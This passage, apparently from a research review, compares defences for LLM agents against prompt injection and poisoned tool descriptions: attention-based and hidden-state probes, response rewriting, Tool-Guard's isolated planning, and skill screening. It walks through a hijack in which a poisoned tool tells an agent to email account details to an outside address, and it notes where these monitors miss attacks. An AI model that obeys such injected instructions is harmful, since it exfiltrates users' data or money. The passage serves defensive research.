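MindGuard also assumes that only the user's request and the called tool's own description should influence a call. An honest description that says "call the login tool first" breaks this assumption, so MindGuard may flag calls that follow it. The researchers leave out cases where the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, so they did not test protection against harmful code in that tool. They argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without attracting attention, but they present this as plausible rather than proven.

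### Detecting a hijack before the call

In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a different internal signal. They trained a probe on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers produce, to tell whether an agent was being hijacked.

Nine open-weight models worked on simulated banking tasks in which tools returned text containing malicious instructions. Each model faced 576 cases, one for each combination of 16 tasks, nine attacker goals and four attack styles. The attacks hijacked between 82% and 100% of runs, depending on the model.

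Six common defences, including a warning in the prompt and a language-model judge, barely helped the three models whose results the paper lists. For Qwen3-14B, the hijack rate was 81.9% without a defence and slightly higher with each of the six, including 83.9% with the judge.

The probe did much better. The researchers recorded normal and hijacked runs, trained probes on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. They read the hidden state when the tool's output entered the context and again when the model started to write its next call. The table shows the share of hijacked runs that the probe detected while flagging 5% of normal ones.

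| Model | When tool output arrives | When the model writes the call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.7% | 67.0% |

Across all nine models, the earlier probe detected at least 85.7% of hijacked runs, early enough for a host to stop the agent before it sends any money.

The probe may be detecting the malicious text rather than whether the model will follow it. Three of the models were hijacked in every attacked run, so their normal examples presumably came from runs without an attack. A probe could separate those two groups just by detecting the attack. That would still be useful, but it is easier than predicting whether the agent will comply.

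The training and test runs also used the same kinds of attack and the same banking tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the probe would detect unfamiliar attacks. The attacks were in the output that tools returned, so the probe would need a separate test on poisoned tool descriptions. A 5% false-positive rate is high for a probe that checks every tool output, because one false alarm can stop a whole task.

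Like MindGuard, the probe needs access to the model's internals. It also needs recordings of attacks on that particular model, because the most informative layer varied from the 2nd to the 53rd.

### Rewriting what the service returns

In SafeMCP, Fang and colleagues also tested an active defence that used GPT-4o-mini to extract the useful information from each service's response. This generally lowered both the attack success rate and a separate measure of harm for all the attacks and all three agent models. The paper shows the size of the reductions only in charts.

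Rewriting sometimes removed useful content too. GPT-4o-mini could fail to extract the information the agent needed, or refuse to help at all. (The paper's measure of this cost is called "relative accuracy loss", and it fell. That sounds like an improvement, but Fang and colleagues explain the fall by the lost content, so the measure seems to show how much accuracy remains.)

How the model does the rewriting probably matters a lot. Zhu and colleagues tried paraphrasing as one of six defences, and the hijack rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 99.8% with it and 97.4% without it. A faithful paraphrase preserves any malicious instruction in the original text. Fang and colleagues' version asks for the useful information and filters out the rest, which may explain why it worked better.

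The host needs access only to the service's output, but it must make another model call for every response. The defence in SafeMCP rewrites responses but not tool descriptions, so a poisoned description still reaches the agent. A rewriting model also has no obvious way to detect a false price in an otherwise ordinary answer.

### Limiting what a description can influence

Isolated planning deals with poisoned descriptions more directly. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tool-Guard, a system in which the agent chooses its next step without seeing all the tools together.

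In the main example, a user asks an agent to transfer $5,000 between two accounts. One tool's description includes a reasonable instruction to confirm the user's identity before any financial operation. A backup tool's description includes an instruction to email the account details to an outside address before a transfer.

Tool-Guard would handle the attack as follows:

1. All the tools start in one group. The poisoned description leads the model to propose a call to the email tool.
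2. Before the call runs, an alignment check asks whether it serves the user's request. A suspicion check asks whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool output. This call fails because the user never asked for an email and the address appears in neither place.
3. Tool-Guard moves the email tool into a separate "influenced" group. It does not need to work out which description caused the problem.
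4. The model plans twice, once for each group. It now sees the email tool without the poisoned description, and the poisoned description without the email tool. In either plan it can answer that no tool is suitable.
5. The agent continues with whichever plan contains a valid step, here the identity check.

The email tool remains available, so the agent can still use it if the user does want to send an email. A false alarm therefore only adds a round of planning.

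The suspicion check should also help when the agent calls the right tool with a wrong argument, such as an attacker's email address. This kind of attack was the most successful in MCPTox.

Shi and colleagues first tested five existing defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model and about 40% of the tools poisoned. One defence removed tools whose descriptions did not fit the task. With all five, the agents still completed most of their tasks, but attack success stayed relatively high. Shi and colleagues report that Tool-Guard reduced attack success to a negligible level without much loss of usefulness, including against attacks adapted to the defence. With Tool-Guard, the agent used about 1.5 times as many tokens as without a defence.

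Tool-Guard needs control over how the agent plans, but not access to the model's internals. Its main weakness is that it separates tools only after a call fails a check. An instruction to report a cryptocurrency price 10% too low, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, may never cause a suspicious call. The threat model also excludes tools whose code misbehaves, such as one that secretly copies passwords.

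### Where self-assessment still helps

These defences differ in what they need and when they act. The figures below come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Added cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined skill-vetter prompt, with DeepSeek-V4 | 58% to 96% | 0.3% to 3.3% | About 0.7 cents per skill | The skill's files |
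| SkillScreen | 96% to 97% | 3.3% to 36% | About 0.3 seconds per skill | SKILL.md and labelled examples |
| MindGuard, with Qwen3-8B | 91% | 0% to 0.9% | Under a second per call | The model's attention weights |
| Probe | 86% to 100% | 5% | One small classifier per model | The model's hidden states and recorded attacks |
| Active defence | No verdict | No verdict | One model call per response | The service's output |
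| Isolated planning | No verdict on the tool | No verdict on the tool | About 50% more tokens | The agent's planning process |

A self-assessment step is most useful before a tool is installed. The backbone model is already available to run it, and checking each version once takes less compute than checking every call. When the tool's code is available, this step can also check for hidden code, which most runtime defences don't address.

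The screen should not decide which tools get runtime protection, though. Suppose that a judge misses 20% of malicious tools, a runtime defence stops 90% of attacks, and the two fail independently:

| Policy | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Reject flagged tools, with no runtime defence | 20% |
| Use the runtime defence on every tool, with no screen | 10% |
| Use the runtime defence only on flagged tools | 28% |
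| Reject flagged tools and use the runtime defence on the rest | 2% |

In the third policy, the tools that fool the judge also escape the runtime defence. The fourth works far better, although its failures may overlap more than this example assumes. A host that doesn't want to lose every flagged tool could reject only those for which the judge describes a specific attack and keep the others under the runtime defence, perhaps with fewer permissions.

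A second judge can reduce false alarms, but requiring both judges to agree also makes the screen miss more attacks. Huang and colleagues considered using a precise language-model judge to check SkillScreen's warnings. On skills from new sources, this would have lowered the detection rate to 42.7%, because the second judge would have rejected many correct warnings.

Filtering the text before the judge reads it also saves money. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* uses a model with half a billion parameters to rank a skill's passages by how much attention they receive. A larger model then judges only the top passages. The small model is separate from the agent, so the method works even when the agent runs on a closed commercial model.

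In a test with 21 malicious skills, the top ten passages included the malicious one 95% of the time. The method caught about as many malicious skills as having the larger model read every skill in full, while sending that model 2.8 times fewer tokens. In most of the cases it missed, the larger model had received the malicious passage and judged it harmless.
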